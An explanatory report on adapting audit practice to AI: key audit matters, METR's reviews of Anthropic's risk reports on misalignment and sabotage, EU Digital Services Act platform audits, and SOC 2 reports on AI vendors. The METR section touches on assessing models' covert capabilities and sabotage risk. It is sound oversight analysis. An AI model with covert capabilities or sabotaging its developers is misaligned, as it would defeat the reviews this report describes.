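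Key audit matters are the issues that mattered most in the year's audit. International standards require auditors of listed companies to describe them and explain why each was significant and how the audit dealt with it. For the chatbot, one might be deciding which conversations counted as emergencies. For example, it is unclear whether "my chest feels odd" describes a listed symptom. The auditor could report that two clinicians classified each conversation separately, that they disagreed about 6% of them, and that a third clinician decided those cases. A buyer would then know how much the clean opinion depended on judgement.

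Neither device can replace a modified opinion, so the auditor could not issue a clean opinion and mention the Polish failures only as a key audit matter. IAASA also prohibits a key audit matters section in a report that disclaims an opinion, unless the law requires that section. A description of careful testing could easily lead readers to trust figures on which the auditor has declined to give an opinion.

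### When one model serves many products

"Pervasive" is easier to judge in a set of accounts than in an AI system, because the auditor can compare an error with total assets or profit. Suppose the vendor runs ten health products on one model and makes its emergency claim about all ten together. The model often misreads descriptions of a stroke. Filters catch the fault in eight products, but the other two handle 60% of all emergency conversations. Under the 50% guide, the fault is pervasive if the auditor counts conversations (60%) but not if the auditor counts products (20%).

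When the claim is about past performance, a fault in the shared model does not seem pervasive just because all the vendor's products use that model. The auditor is judging how far the claim was wrong, and in eight products the filters kept it true. The case for calling the fault pervasive is much stronger when the claim is about the model itself, or about the vendor's process for testing it, because the same fault then undermines the claim wherever the model is used.

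The way a vendor bundles its claims can therefore determine the opinion. If the vendor makes a separate claim for each of ten products, the auditor could reject two and pass eight, but if it makes one claim for all ten, an adverse opinion would cover the sound products too. Under IAASA's standard, a financial auditor who gives an adverse opinion on the whole accounts cannot also give a clean opinion on part of them in the same report. A vendor could also bundle the two bad products with 50 trivial ones so that the fault looks confined. The auditor should settle the unit of comparison before testing begins.

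The standard also requires auditors, in "extremely rare circumstances", to disclaim an opinion even when they have enough evidence about each of several uncertainties, because they can't tell how the uncertainties might interact. This rule may matter more for AI than for accounts. For example, an AI auditor might have measured how often a filter, a monitor and a human reviewer each fail, but not know how often they fail together.

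### What evaluators of frontier models publish

Developers of frontier models report test results in system cards, which they publish alongside new models. A system card corresponds to management's statement, not to an auditor's opinion on it, because the developer is assessing its own product. This is true even when the findings are frank. For example, Anthropic writes that its Mythos 5 model, without safeguards, could significantly help well-resourced attackers, and calls a related judgement much less clear than for earlier models.

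METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, comes closer with its written reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, in which the company argues that the risks from its models are low. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026), for example, breaks its case on misalignment (models acting against their developers' intentions) into eight numbered claims, including that "models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities".

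Anthropic shared redacted and unredacted drafts with METR for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), and METR agreed with Anthropic's assessment. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (May 2026) was much more critical. Anthropic had argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or a weaker model, automating research and development. METR wrote, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion." It objected to the small sample and coarse questions in a staff survey that Anthropic relied on, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, because of evidence that had emerged since the model's release, including METR's own tests.

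The opinion would depend on which claim the auditor was examining. If the claim was "the risk is very low", the auditor could give a clean opinion, since auditors may rely on evidence that the company didn't supply. If it was "this report establishes that the risk is very low", the same findings would probably lead to an adverse opinion.

The terms of METR's reviews of Anthropic have varied. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and the company could redact their review or veto its publication. Anthropic made no redactions, and they kept their conclusions. Five days before the review was published, Anthropic had announced "employee-like access" for a METR team on newer terms in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026).

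The latest review came out on November 5 as part of a larger project. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for over eleven weeks. METR held about fifteen interviews, studied internal data and took no payment, though Anthropic provided free use of its models. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that Anthropic could decline individual requests and that METR neither asked for nor received access to try the unreleased models.

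METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that "catastrophic risks from July 15th models were low", but calls it "plausible that they had crossed their early warning threshold at the time". Brinsa describes a related difference between the public and private versions of Anthropic's report. The public version stated that AI was speeding up the company's research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, the company gave a central estimate just below two. It considered that estimate more likely too high than too low, but still thought it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. An auditor might well call the public wording a material misstatement, like an error that moves a hiring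 ratio across the four-fifths line.

These reviews contain several elements of an audit opinion. An outside organisation examines an identified statement, explains what access it had and gives a conclusion with reasons. However, the reviews have no assurance level, materiality threshold, criteria from a recognised body or fixed vocabulary. The nearest audit equivalent of "plausible that they had crossed" the threshold is probably a qualification for the "possible effects" of something the auditor could not settle. The wording is neither a finding of misstatement nor a statement that the evidence was insufficient.

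METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the larger project's main report, discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, though METR could list the important evidence it was unable to discuss. Readers of a financial audit opinion don't see the auditor's files either. But under IAASA's standard, an auditor who finds that a company's accounts omit a required disclosure must describe the omission and, where practicable and lawful, include the missing information. METR has no comparable rule for what a risk report must disclose.

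### What readers think an opinion means

Auditors have long known that the public expects more from an audit than it provides, and call the difference the expectation gap. In *An Empirical Study of the Audit Expectation-Performance Gap* (1993), Brenda Porter surveyed auditors, company officers, financial professionals and the public in New Zealand. She attributed about half of the gap to reasonable expectations that auditing standards did not require auditors to meet, 34% to unreasonable expectations, and 16% to auditors doing their existing duties badly.

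All three problems could arise with the chatbot's clean report. A patient may take it to mean that the chatbot never gives dangerous advice, which no auditor could establish. A hospital may assume that the auditor also checked recommended doses, which was feasible but outside the claim. And the auditor may have missed the Polish failures through carelessness. Better wording might correct the patient's mistake, but the hospital needs a broader claim, and the third problem requires a better auditor.

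Wording alone will probably not remove the gap. In the experiment by Bhaskar and colleagues, MBA students knew the assurance level and still trusted a limited assurance report more than auditors did.

When evaluators publish a long, careful report without a one-line verdict, someone else will write the verdict for them. Most of the METR team judged that Anthropic was likely improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in an earlier period, and would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or three times. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) summarised this as Anthropic developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year ago, omitting both the restriction to well-specified tasks and the wide range.

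### Graded findings or a fixed verdict

*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that verdicts are premature. Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, says that AI companies' claims about losing control of their systems are too imprecise for anyone to verify, and that there are no settled methods for measuring that risk. Cotra therefore wants evaluators to investigate open questions and publish as much of the underlying evidence as they can. Rival companies could then copy what works, and outside scientists could reach their own conclusions and tell a demanding evaluator from a friendly one, which is very hard to do from a verdict alone.

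Grades can also record changes that a clean opinion would not. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's commentary on the company's report, Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". An auditor who found both ratings accurate would have given the same clean opinion both times.

A fixed form of opinion is harder to soften. IAASA requires the heading "Adverse Opinion" above an adverse opinion, and the auditor must quantify a misstated amount where practicable. An auditor who gives an adverse opinion must still describe any other problem that would have modified the opinion. By contrast, Anthropic could accurately quote METR's May review as agreeing with its conclusion, and a critic could accurately quote the same review as finding the report inadequate. A fixed form also lets a buyer compare two vendors, which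 is difficult when one developer's "low" risk may be another's "moderate".

An audit report can contain both an overall conclusion and detailed findings. ISAE 3000 lets an auditor add findings and recommendations if the report keeps them clearly separate from the conclusion. SOC 2 reports list individual test failures below the opinion, and the European Union's platform audits allow a "positive with comments" opinion. Brundage and colleagues propose a standard structure for frontier audit reports that covers scope, assurance level, conclusions, reasoning and recommendations. The public might see a redacted version, while the board and in some cases a regulator would get the full text.

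The four existing opinions work well for a narrow claim like the chatbot's. But a clean opinion on a claim that catastrophic risk is low would suggest more certainty than anyone has. A reviewer could still state whether they agree, disagree or cannot tell for each of the developer's claims, and put the narrative underneath. Under that scheme, METR would probably have put "agree" on the level of risk and "cannot tell" on the threshold in its November review.

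## The European Union's reasonable-assurance audits of large platforms

The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) is the largest attempt so far to apply auditing concepts to algorithmic systems by law. Its strictest duties apply to online platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. Article 37 requires each of these services to hire an independent auditor at least once a year, give the auditor access to all relevant data and premises, and publish the report. If the opinion is not positive, the auditor must recommend ways to comply, and the service must publish its response.

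The audit covers dozens of obligations. Some are specific, such as telling users promptly what happened to their reports of illegal content. Others are broad, such as the requirement in Articles 34 and 35 to assess and reduce "systemic risks" to fundamental rights, elections and public health. These include risks from recommender systems, the algorithms that choose what each user sees.

### The rules for auditors

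The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024) requires reasonable assurance on every obligation, so platforms cannot choose the cheaper limited assurance.

The regulation defines the three standard audit risks in an unusual way. Inherent risk is the risk of non-compliance that comes from the service, its context or the obligation itself. Control risk and detection risk concern misstatements, as in a financial audit, but a "misstatement" here is an omission, misrepresentation or error in what the platform gives the auditor. A platform that ignores reports of illegal content and gives the auditor accurate logs showing that it did so has broken the law without making a misstatement. Multiplying the three risks would make little sense because they don't all measure the same kind of failure, and the regulation does not require auditors to do it.

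This definition of misstatement does help when a platform gives the auditor a tamer recommender system than its users get. That would be a misstatement, because the definition covers errors in the testing environment.

The EU defines the materiality threshold as the point beyond which deviations or misstatements, alone or together, "would reasonably affect the audit findings, conclusions and opinions". ISAE 3000 instead bases materiality on the effect on readers' decisions. The EU definition is close to circular, because the auditor needs a threshold to reach those conclusions.

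For every obligation, the auditor must test the platform's controls and analyse other evidence of compliance, including evidence about algorithms. The auditor is required to test whether the platform actually complies, including by testing its algorithms, only if they have reasonable doubts or consider such tests necessary. The regulation's introductory text suggests reproducing the platform's accuracy figures, running simulations, collecting data from the live service and trying to defeat its safeguards. It also mentions chat functions based on large language models. Samples must be representative and take account of personalisation, changes to the service and groups such as minors.

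The auditor reaches one of three conclusions on each obligation:

- "Positive" means that the platform complied.
- "Positive with comments" means that it complied, but the auditor has remarks on its benchmarks or recommends improvements that do not affect the conclusion.
- "Negative" means that it did not comply.

If the auditor cannot reach reasonable assurance either way, the report must explain why. Most auditors call this a disclaimer.

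A single negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative. The rule does not distinguish between confined and pervasive problems, as financial auditors do. Google reported that its five audited services complied with 331 of 352 obligations (94%) in the second round, and pointed out that one failure is enough for a negative opinion on a service. The audit report that Google (2025) published for its Play store labels some results "negative – except for", which resembles a qualified opinion.

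### Results of the first two rounds

Nineteen services published their first audit reports in late 2024. Three large accounting firms audited 17 of the services. *Doing Audits Right?* (Sekwenz, Gsenger and colleagues, 2025) compared what the auditors disclosed about their samples.

| Auditor | Services audited in the first round | Sampling method disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| EY | Apple's App Store, Facebook, Instagram, Pinterest, Snapchat, YouTube, and Google's Search, Maps, Play and Shopping | Pass-or-fail samples, usually of 25 items |
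| Deloitte | Bing, Booking.com, LinkedIn, Zalando | Statistical and judgement-based samples, with few details |
| KPMG | AliExpress, Amazon, TikTok | Random samples, larger where controls were riskier |
| FTI Consulting | X | Random samples |
| Holistic AI | Wikipedia | Non-statistical methods, with no figures |

Four more services joined the second round, in late 2025. KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) gives these results for the two years.

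| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Services with a positive overall opinion | 0 | 1 (Stripchat) |
| Positive with comments | 1 (Wikipedia) | 1 (Snapchat) |
| Negative | 16 | 19 |
| No overall opinion | 2 | 2 (Facebook and Instagram) |
| Obligations with a positive conclusion | 72% | 79% |
| Positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Negative | 11% | 6% |

The fall in negative conclusions is only limited evidence of improvement. The percentages for obligations add up to 100 without any share for disclaimers, so they seem to cover only the obligations on which auditors reached a conclusion. The second year also includes different services, and KPMG was one of the auditors. Its count of missing overall opinions is not entirely consistent, since KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2025) adds AliExpress to Facebook and Instagram, making three services in the first round.

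Auditors often found breaches of specific duties. Article 16(5) requires platforms to notify people of decisions on their reports and explain how to challenge them, and 43% of second-round conclusions on it were negative. On the much vaguer duty to reduce systemic risks, only 9% were negative, while 43% were positive with comments and 17% were disclaimers.

### Samples of 25

EY normally tested 25 items from populations of more than 250 and 10% of smaller populations, with a minimum of five items. If it found an exception among the 25, it tested at least 15 more. Its Snapchat report stated a materiality threshold of 95%, with an actual or projected error of 5%, which presumably means that an error rate above 5% was material. KPMG's AliExpress report also used a 5% figure for exceptions.

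A sample of 25 is too small to support a 5% threshold by itself. Ruling out a failure rate above 5% with 95% confidence takes 59 items with no failures, while 25 items with no failures rule out only rates above about 11%. EY also examined controls, settings and code. But a platform may handle reports well in English and badly in Maltese, and a sample of 25 spread evenly across the EU's 24 official languages would include only about one item in each.

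Sekwenz and colleagues propose that auditors examine the content itself. For each risk, such as illegal hate speech, the auditor would draw a sample of posts, divided where necessary by country or language. Two people would independently judge every post against a codebook based on the law, and a supervisory team would settle their disagreements. Auditors can sample posts before moderation to see what users upload, or afterwards to see what the platform missed.

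This method would test results as well as procedures, but the paper only proposes it and does not try it out. The judges would also need to see whole conversations, because "Yes, let's do that" is harmless in most threads but may be illegal as a reply to an antisemitic post. Sekwenz and colleagues could assess only what the reports disclosed, so some auditors may have sampled more carefully than the comparison suggests.

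### What the auditors excluded

The biggest gaps in the audits concerned obligations that the Commission was already investigating. *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (Holznagel, 2025) lists 14 provisions on which EY gave no conclusion for Facebook, and six that KPMG skipped for TikTok. The lists include the core duties on systemic risk and the protection of minors. EY explained that the Commission's investigations might produce significant contrary evidence, and stated that Facebook had cooperated fully.

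The firms were following guidance from the European Contact Group, an industry body to which EY, Deloitte and KPMG belong. Albert (2025), in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, suspects that the firms feared legal trouble if the Commission later contradicted them. Holznagel finds nothing in Article 37 that permits such gaps.

EY's argument has some merit, since an auditor who knows that someone else may hold important evidence should be cautious. But the regulation treats outside warnings of risk as grounds for reasonable doubt, which requires the auditor to run tests, so an investigation is better treated as a reason to test more. FTI audited X while the Commission was investigating it and still reached conclusions on systemic risk.

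Auditors also limited the assurance they gave on algorithms. In its YouTube report, EY declined to give any assurance on the "design, operation, and monitoring of the algorithmic systems", and KPMG and Deloitte made similar statements. EY did examine parts of these systems as evidence of compliance. A reader who sees "reasonable assurance" on the duty to reduce a recommender system's risks would hardly expect the auditor to give no assurance on how that system works.

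EY and Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, also agreed that EY would not give opinions on legal interpretation. Where the law was vague, EY used Meta's definitions. For example, Facebook defined a "timely" decision on a complaint as one made within 72 hours. It counted a user as "frequently" posting clearly illegal content after seven violations in a year, and then blocked the user for 24 hours in the relevant country. Holznagel calls that benchmark surprisingly lenient and found no case in which EY told Facebook that a definition was inadequate.

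### Missing evidence in X's first audit

FTI's report, published as X's *Independent Audit Article 37 of Regulation (EU) 2022/2065 (Digital Services Act)*, covers August 24, 2023, to August 23, 2024. Early in the report, FTI states that the audit did not assess every applicable obligation, because the report "omits the assessment of any obligations where insufficient evidence was available".

An omission is harder to notice than a disclaimer because a reader has to compare the list of audited obligations with the law to find it. FTI's list has nothing under Article 23, which requires platforms to suspend users who frequently post clearly illegal content. The title of Article 23 does appear, but next to the number and paragraphs of Article 24. The list does not show whether FTI lacked evidence on Article 23 or made a clerical error.

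FTI was more open about another gap, reporting that it could not gather enough evidence to determine whether X handled reports of illegal content in a timely, diligent, non-arbitrary and objective way. This is in effect a disclaimer of opinion on one of the act's most important duties.

Missing records can also be evidence of a breach. Article 34(3) requires platforms to keep the documents behind their risk assessments. According to Albert, FTI could not verify that X had kept or even created them, and gave no conclusion. But a negative conclusion may be justified when an auditor asks for legally required records and the platform cannot produce them. FTI was stricter when X said it had a separate assessment of data-related risks but failed to produce it. FTI listed this among the shortcomings behind its negative conclusions on systemic risk.

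FTI explained its assurance standard poorly. It defined reasonable assurance as comfort "short of a guarantee but considered adequate given the likely benefits achieved", and said it did so because there was no other pertinent definition. The delegated regulation already contained one, which requires a high level of assurance and does not mention benefits. KPMG found that 17 of the 19 first-round reports used ISAE 3000. The two exceptions were Wikipedia's report and FTI's report on X, which was the most critical of the round.

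X declined to follow FTI's recommendations on systemic risk, citing the Commission's investigation and uncertainty about the law. It then replaced FTI with BDO, a member of the European Contact Group. In the second round, BDO gave no conclusion on the obligations under investigation. KPMG reports that BDO's conclusions on individual obligations were all positive, some with comments, but that BDO gave a negative overall opinion because of the number of investigations. The regulation allows a negative overall opinion only if at least one conclusion is negative. EY faced the same problem when auditing Facebook and Instagram, but gave no overall opinion.

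### How auditors tested recommender systems

*Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) examines four first-round reports, about 180 pages in all, on YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. Two of the researchers read every report in full. The team then recorded how the auditors tested three kinds of duty on each platform: control over recommendations, the ban on using profiles to target advertisements at minors, and the ban on using sensitive data to target advertisements.

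The auditors tested users' control over recommendations in different ways. For YouTube, EY compared the system's output before and after a user changed the settings, and concluded that the settings influenced it. For Facebook and Instagram, EY checked that users could find and change the option, which shows that a control exists but not that it works. KPMG tried to determine whether TikTok's options had worked throughout the year, but could not get enough evidence about all the changes to the system.

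Even the YouTube test leaves many questions unanswered. EY did not report how much the recommendations changed, and a small difference straight after the switch might disappear as the system learns from what the user watches next. Holznagel describes a related problem at Facebook and Instagram, where campaigners had complained that the legally required option without profiling did not stay switched on. EY did not mention this as a problem.

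Solarova and colleagues found similar differences in the audits of advertising to minors. EY wrote that it had validated YouTube's classification of minors and adults "with reasonable accuracy", but gave no method or error rate. For Meta, EY accepted the age users stated. Solarova and colleagues also observe that KPMG gave TikTok negative conclusions where it admitted the limits of its tests, while other platforms received positive conclusions based on less well-supported claims. If KPMG's only problem was a lack of evidence, the regulation called for an explanation rather than a negative conclusion.

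The study covers only two audit firms and four of the eight social media platforms in the first round, and leaves out X. It also relies on the public versions of the reports, so it would miss any error rate that EY may have recorded in a confidential annex.

Solarova and colleagues recommend adding behavioural tests with automated accounts. In their example, accounts posing as 14- to 17-year-olds and as 18- to 25-year-olds show the same interests for 20 days, and the auditor counts the advertisements that match those interests. If the minors' accounts do not get significantly fewer matches than the adults', the researchers would conclude that the platform is profiling minors. That inference is unsound because a test with too few accounts would usually find no significant difference even if the platform obeyed the law. The auditor should instead set a maximum acceptable level of matching in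 advance and use enough accounts to measure the actual level. The researchers acknowledge that existing tests of this kind are artificial and hard to replicate.

They also overstate the limits of traditional audits when they argue that these can examine a system only at one moment. Auditors working under ISAE 3000 can repeat a test through the year or sample logs from the whole period. KPMG's difficulty with TikTok suggests that platforms should keep better records of changes to their algorithms.

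### Missing criteria or missing tests

Brown defends these audits by arguing that the assurance framework worked and only technical criteria were missing. The results give this some support, since auditors found many breaches where the law set a concrete duty but were vague about the rest. KPMG similarly found that many platforms had set benchmarks that were ambiguous or hard to audit.

Critics reply that auditors checked procedures when they should have checked behaviour. Platforms must assess risks before launching a feature that is likely to have a critical impact on those risks. Albert notes that the auditors of AliExpress, Booking.com and Google Search recommended clearer internal policies on when to carry out these assessments. They did not say whether any particular feature should have been assessed, which would have required them to decide what "critical" meant.

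Missing criteria explain that example fairly well, but they do not explain the recommender tests or the disclaimers. EY applied the same provision to YouTube and Facebook in the same year, but checked the system's output for one platform and only the availability of the option for the other. The disclaimers depended on whether the Commission was investigating.

Holznagel also thinks the legal framework is sound, but concludes instead that auditors, who already had the right to see the data and test the algorithms, should have interpreted the law themselves, even if they sometimes disagreed. That view understates the regulation's faults. The regulation tells auditors to base their criteria on the platform's benchmarks, and its introductory text recommends "positive with comments" when a platform meets its own benchmark but the auditor has reservations about it. A cautious firm could follow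 that advice and approve a lenient definition.

### The Commission's response

According to Albert, the Commission had not formally addressed the disclaimers by December 2025. It had enforced the act through its own investigations, and on December 5 it fined X €120 million for breaching transparency duties. Its investigation into X's handling of systemic risk was still open.

The Commission and national regulators searched the platforms' risk assessments and audits for the most common risks and published the resulting report in November 2025 (Scott, 2025, *Assessing What an EU Report Says About Systemic Risks*). Agence Europe's *Commission identifies massive risks on online platforms* calls the report's conclusions "accommodating", despite the scale of the risks it identified. The campaign group Liberties compared two years of platforms' own risk reports and found no meaningful change in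 how the platforms dealt with threats to elections and public debate. The improvement in audit opinions over the same period may therefore be due more to better documentation than to safer platforms.

The Commission has begun to supply some of the missing criteria. In July 2025 it published non-binding guidelines on protecting minors, which KPMG expects to become the main benchmark for that duty. Under the guidelines, asking users their age is not a sufficient age check. An auditor can now assess a platform's age checks against this public text as well as the platform's own definition.

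## SOC 2 reports on AI vendors

The DSA requires large platforms to publish their audits, but most companies that buy an AI service have to rely on whatever report the vendor offers. In the United States this is often a SOC 2 (System and Organization Controls) report, in which a certified public accountant (CPA) gives an opinion on a service provider's controls. Amy Pawlicki, a vice president at the AICPA, said on a Journal of Accountancy podcast, *The risks of quick‑turn SOC engagements and what CPAs should know*, that the opinion carries the same level of assurance as a financial audit.

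Vendors often advertise that they are "SOC 2 certified". Pawlicki rejects the term because SOC 2 examinations differ in what they cover, and a badge on a website does not show the differences. A customer has to read the report to learn what the accountant examined.

### The parts of the report

A law firm wants to buy an assistant that reads contracts and lists risky clauses. The vendor wrote the application but rents the underlying model from a large AI developer. It sends the law firm a SOC 2 report, which has up to five parts, as slides from the University of Waterloo's *Panel on SOC 2 and SOC 2+ Assurance Services* (2025) set out:

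- The auditor's report contains the opinion.
- In management's assertion, the vendor states that its description of the system is accurate and that its controls work.
- The system description explains the service, the people and technology behind it, and the controls.
- The tests and results list each control, what the auditor did to test it and what the auditor found.
- A last part holds other information from the vendor, such as its plans or its replies to the auditor's findings. The opinion does not normally cover this part.

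The auditor uses two sets of criteria. The description criteria specify what the system description must contain, and the Trust Services Criteria specify what the controls must achieve. The AICPA issued both after public consultation, so auditors can presume they are suitable.

The auditor obtains reasonable assurance that the controls worked. In the opinion, the auditor also concludes that the controls gave "reasonable assurance" that the vendor met its service commitments and system requirements, which means that they made this reasonably likely. A vendor can therefore receive a clean opinion even if it occasionally broke a commitment.

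According to the AICPA's *2017 Trust Services Criteria for Security, Availability, Processing Integrity, Confidentiality, and Privacy* (2020), the objectives in a SOC 2 examination come from what the vendor's management has told customers in contracts, service agreements and public statements, and from how the system is supposed to function. The vendor therefore influences what the auditor examines. If an AI vendor's contract with a law firm promises to keep documents confidential but not to find every risky clause, the auditor may have no objective about missed clauses. A developer audited against its own safety framework has a similar advantage, although SOC 2 limits the advantage by using control criteria that the vendor doesn't set.

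### Five categories, of which the vendor may choose one

The Trust Services Criteria fall into five categories. The examples in the last column are invented.

| Category | What the controls should achieve | A control over the contract assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Security | Protect information and systems against unauthorised access, disclosure and damage | Engineers need approval and a second login step to open stored contracts |
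| Availability | Keep the system accessible as promised | The vendor practises restoring the service from a backup |
| Processing integrity | Keep processing complete, valid, accurate, timely and authorised | A check confirms that every page of an uploaded contract reached the model |
| Confidentiality | Protect confidential information until its disposal | The system deletes contracts after 30 days |
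| Privacy | Collect, use, keep and dispose of personal information as promised | Staff answer requests from people who want to see their data |

A set of "common criteria" applies to all five categories. Security requires only these, while each of the other categories adds its own. The common criteria follow the 17 principles of COSO, a general framework for internal control, and add criteria on access, system operations, change management and risk mitigation. The vendor can commission a report on any category or combination, so a report that covers only security is still a full SOC 2 report.

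The criteria for a SOC 2 category can require less than its name suggests. The availability category, for example, sets no minimum level of performance, and the AICPA states that the category does not address what functions a system performs or how easily people can use it.

Even under processing integrity, the auditor reports on controls and measures accuracy against the vendor's objectives. This category looks the most promising for AI because its definition includes "accurate" and refers to processing free from error. Suppose the vendor promises that its assistant finds 95% of termination clauses, and its control is to test each new version on 500 contracts and hold back any that scores below 95%. The auditor can check that the vendor ran the test before all nine releases of the year and held back the two versions that failed. This evidence is useful, but the opinion would not state how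 many clauses the assistant found in the law firm's own contracts, which may be quite different from the 500 test contracts.

### Tests and exceptions

The contract vendor requires a second engineer to approve every change to its software. The auditor inspects a sample of 25 of the year's 1,200 changes and finds two without approval. The report lists these as exceptions, meaning cases where the control did not work as described.

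An auditor does not automatically modify the opinion because of an exception. They consider whether other controls, such as an automatic check that blocks unsafe changes, still met the criterion. A law firm that reads only the clean opinion could miss the two exceptions, which may matter a good deal to it.

The usefulness of a reported exception also depends on how the auditor words it. The AICPA's guidance has addressed how much detail auditors should give when they find exceptions by sampling, according to Baker Tilly, an accounting firm. If the auditor reports that two of 25 sampled changes were unapproved, the reader can work out that the true rate could plausibly be as high as 23%, at 95% confidence, which isn't possible if the report only says "exceptions noted".

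### SOC 1, SOC 2 and SOC 3

Vendors may have several kinds of SOC report, and the numbers do not indicate levels of quality.

| Report | What it covers | Who may use it |
|---|---|---|
| SOC 1 | Controls that affect customers' financial reporting, such as those of a payroll processor | Customers and their auditors |
| SOC 2 | Controls over one or more of the five categories | Customers and others who know enough about the system |
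| SOC 3 | The same categories as SOC 2, with an opinion but no list of tests and results | Anyone, so the vendor can use it for marketing |

An AI system could fall under SOC 1 if, for example, it calculated insurance reserves that end up in a customer's accounts. For the contract assistant, the law firm needs the SOC 2 report because a SOC 3 report would leave out the exceptions and the tests behind the opinion.

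SOC 1 and SOC 2 reports come in two types. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls at a particular date. A Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, and only this type describes the auditor's tests in detail. A Type 1 report as of June 30 could show that the vendor's system was set up to require a second engineer's approval, but not that engineers had bypassed the requirement in March. For a product that changes every few weeks, a Type 1 report is weak evidence of anything after its date.

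Even Type 2 reports leave gaps if the periods they cover don't add up to the full year. Baker Tilly gives the example of an annual report that covers nine months and leaves three unexamined. The vendor may cover such a gap with a letter stating that nothing important has changed, but the letter is only management's own assertion.

The AICPA created SOC 2 in response to the misuse of an older report. According to the Waterloo slides, service providers had been using standards designed for controls over financial reporting to offer assurance about the general reliability of their systems, and SOC 2 was meant to separate the two subjects. AI vendors that hand over a SOC 2 report when a customer asks whether their model is any good are using the report beyond its purpose in much the same way.

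### Following the chain

The contract vendor does not run the model or the computers it runs on. The vendor's auditor can treat the model developer in two ways. Under the inclusive method, the report also covers the developer's relevant controls, so the developer must open its systems to the vendor's auditor and make its own assertion. Under the carve-out method, the report describes what the developer does for the vendor, but the auditor does not examine the developer's controls. A developer with thousands of business customers has little reason to admit each one's auditor, so customers of AI vendors can expect carve-outs.

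When a SOC 2 report carves out the model developer, the audit may not cover everything the vendor promises. Suppose a vendor tells a law firm that it deletes all contracts within 30 days. The auditor confirms that the vendor's own servers do this, but the text of every contract also goes to the model developer, which keeps its own logs. The report lists the controls that the vendor assumes the developer has, including deletion of those logs within 30 days. The auditor's opinion depends on that assumption and gives no assurance that it is true.

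The law firm therefore has to follow the chain:

1. It finds every carved-out company in the description. Here they are the model developer and a cloud provider.
2. It asks for the developer's SOC 2 report. Since use of the report is restricted, the law firm may have to sign a confidentiality agreement or ask the vendor for help.
3. It checks that the report covers the service the vendor uses. A report on the developer's consumer chatbot may not cover the interface through which other companies rent the model.
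4. It compares the categories. If the developer's report covers only security, it may contain nothing about deletion.
5. It looks for the assumed control among the auditor's tests and reads any exceptions.
6. It compares the dates. If the vendor's report runs from October 2025 to September 2026 and the developer's from January to June 2026, six of the twelve months have no assurance about the developer.
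7. It repeats all this for the cloud provider and for any company that the developer's report carves out in turn.

Few customers will do this for every product they buy. They can instead look at how the vendor monitors its suppliers. Under the AICPA's guidance, a SOC 2 report should include controls for this monitoring, according to Baker Tilly. But the monitoring may amount to an employee reading the developer's SOC 2 report once a year. In that case, everyone in the chain is reading reports about security controls, and nobody in it has tested the model's output.

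Vendors list complementary user entity controls, which are things the customer must do for the vendor's controls to achieve their purpose. The contract vendor, for example, might expect the law firm to close the accounts of lawyers who leave. If the firm doesn't, a lawyer who moved to a rival firm in April could still log in and read contracts in June, even if every control at the vendor worked as described.

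This list is worth reading carefully for AI products. A vendor could add that "a qualified lawyer reviews all output before relying on it". This is sensible, but it moves responsibility for missed clauses from the vendor's controls to the customer's. The report's conclusions would then depend on a review that may take up much of the lawyers' time the customer bought the assistant to save.

### What a clean report shows

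A clean Type 2 report on security gives the law firm good evidence on three matters, each with a gap that AI makes wider.

| Matter | What the report supports | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Access | The vendor controlled who could reach its systems and stored contracts | The report carves out the model developer, whose staff can read logged contracts |
| Change management | Staff approved and tested changes before release | The tests showed that the software ran, but nobody checked the answers |
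| Incident response | The vendor investigated and resolved the incidents it identified | Customers reported hundreds of missed clauses, which the vendor did not class as incidents |

These controls are worth having because a stolen password can expose every client's contracts at once, and an attacker who can alter the assistant's instructions can alter its answers. Reliable change records also give an auditor the version history needed to sample the assistant's answers.

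A SOC 2 report does not have to cover accuracy or bias. An assistant that misses one termination clause in eight can run on secure servers, and the CV-screening model that put Hispanic women at a disadvantage could have come from a vendor whose SOC 2 report listed no exceptions. The AICPA says that auditors do not generally use the Trust Services Criteria to report on compliance with laws, so a SOC 2 report would not normally show whether the model met New York's rules.

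Drift, a gradual or sudden change in how well a model performs, is especially easy to miss. Suppose the model developer replaces its model in May, and the share of termination clauses the assistant misses rises from 4% to 15%. The vendor has changed nothing, so its change log has no entry. Every approval is in place, and no one has broken into the system. The auditor correctly gives a clean opinion on the controls, even though the product became much worse that year.

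A vendor's SOC 2 report does not normally cover the source or quality of the developer's training data. But if the vendor has promised not to train models on customers' contracts, that promise is a service commitment, and a report on confidentiality or privacy may well cover the controls behind it. The law firm should look for a specific test of this commitment, because a general control over "data handling" may not include it.

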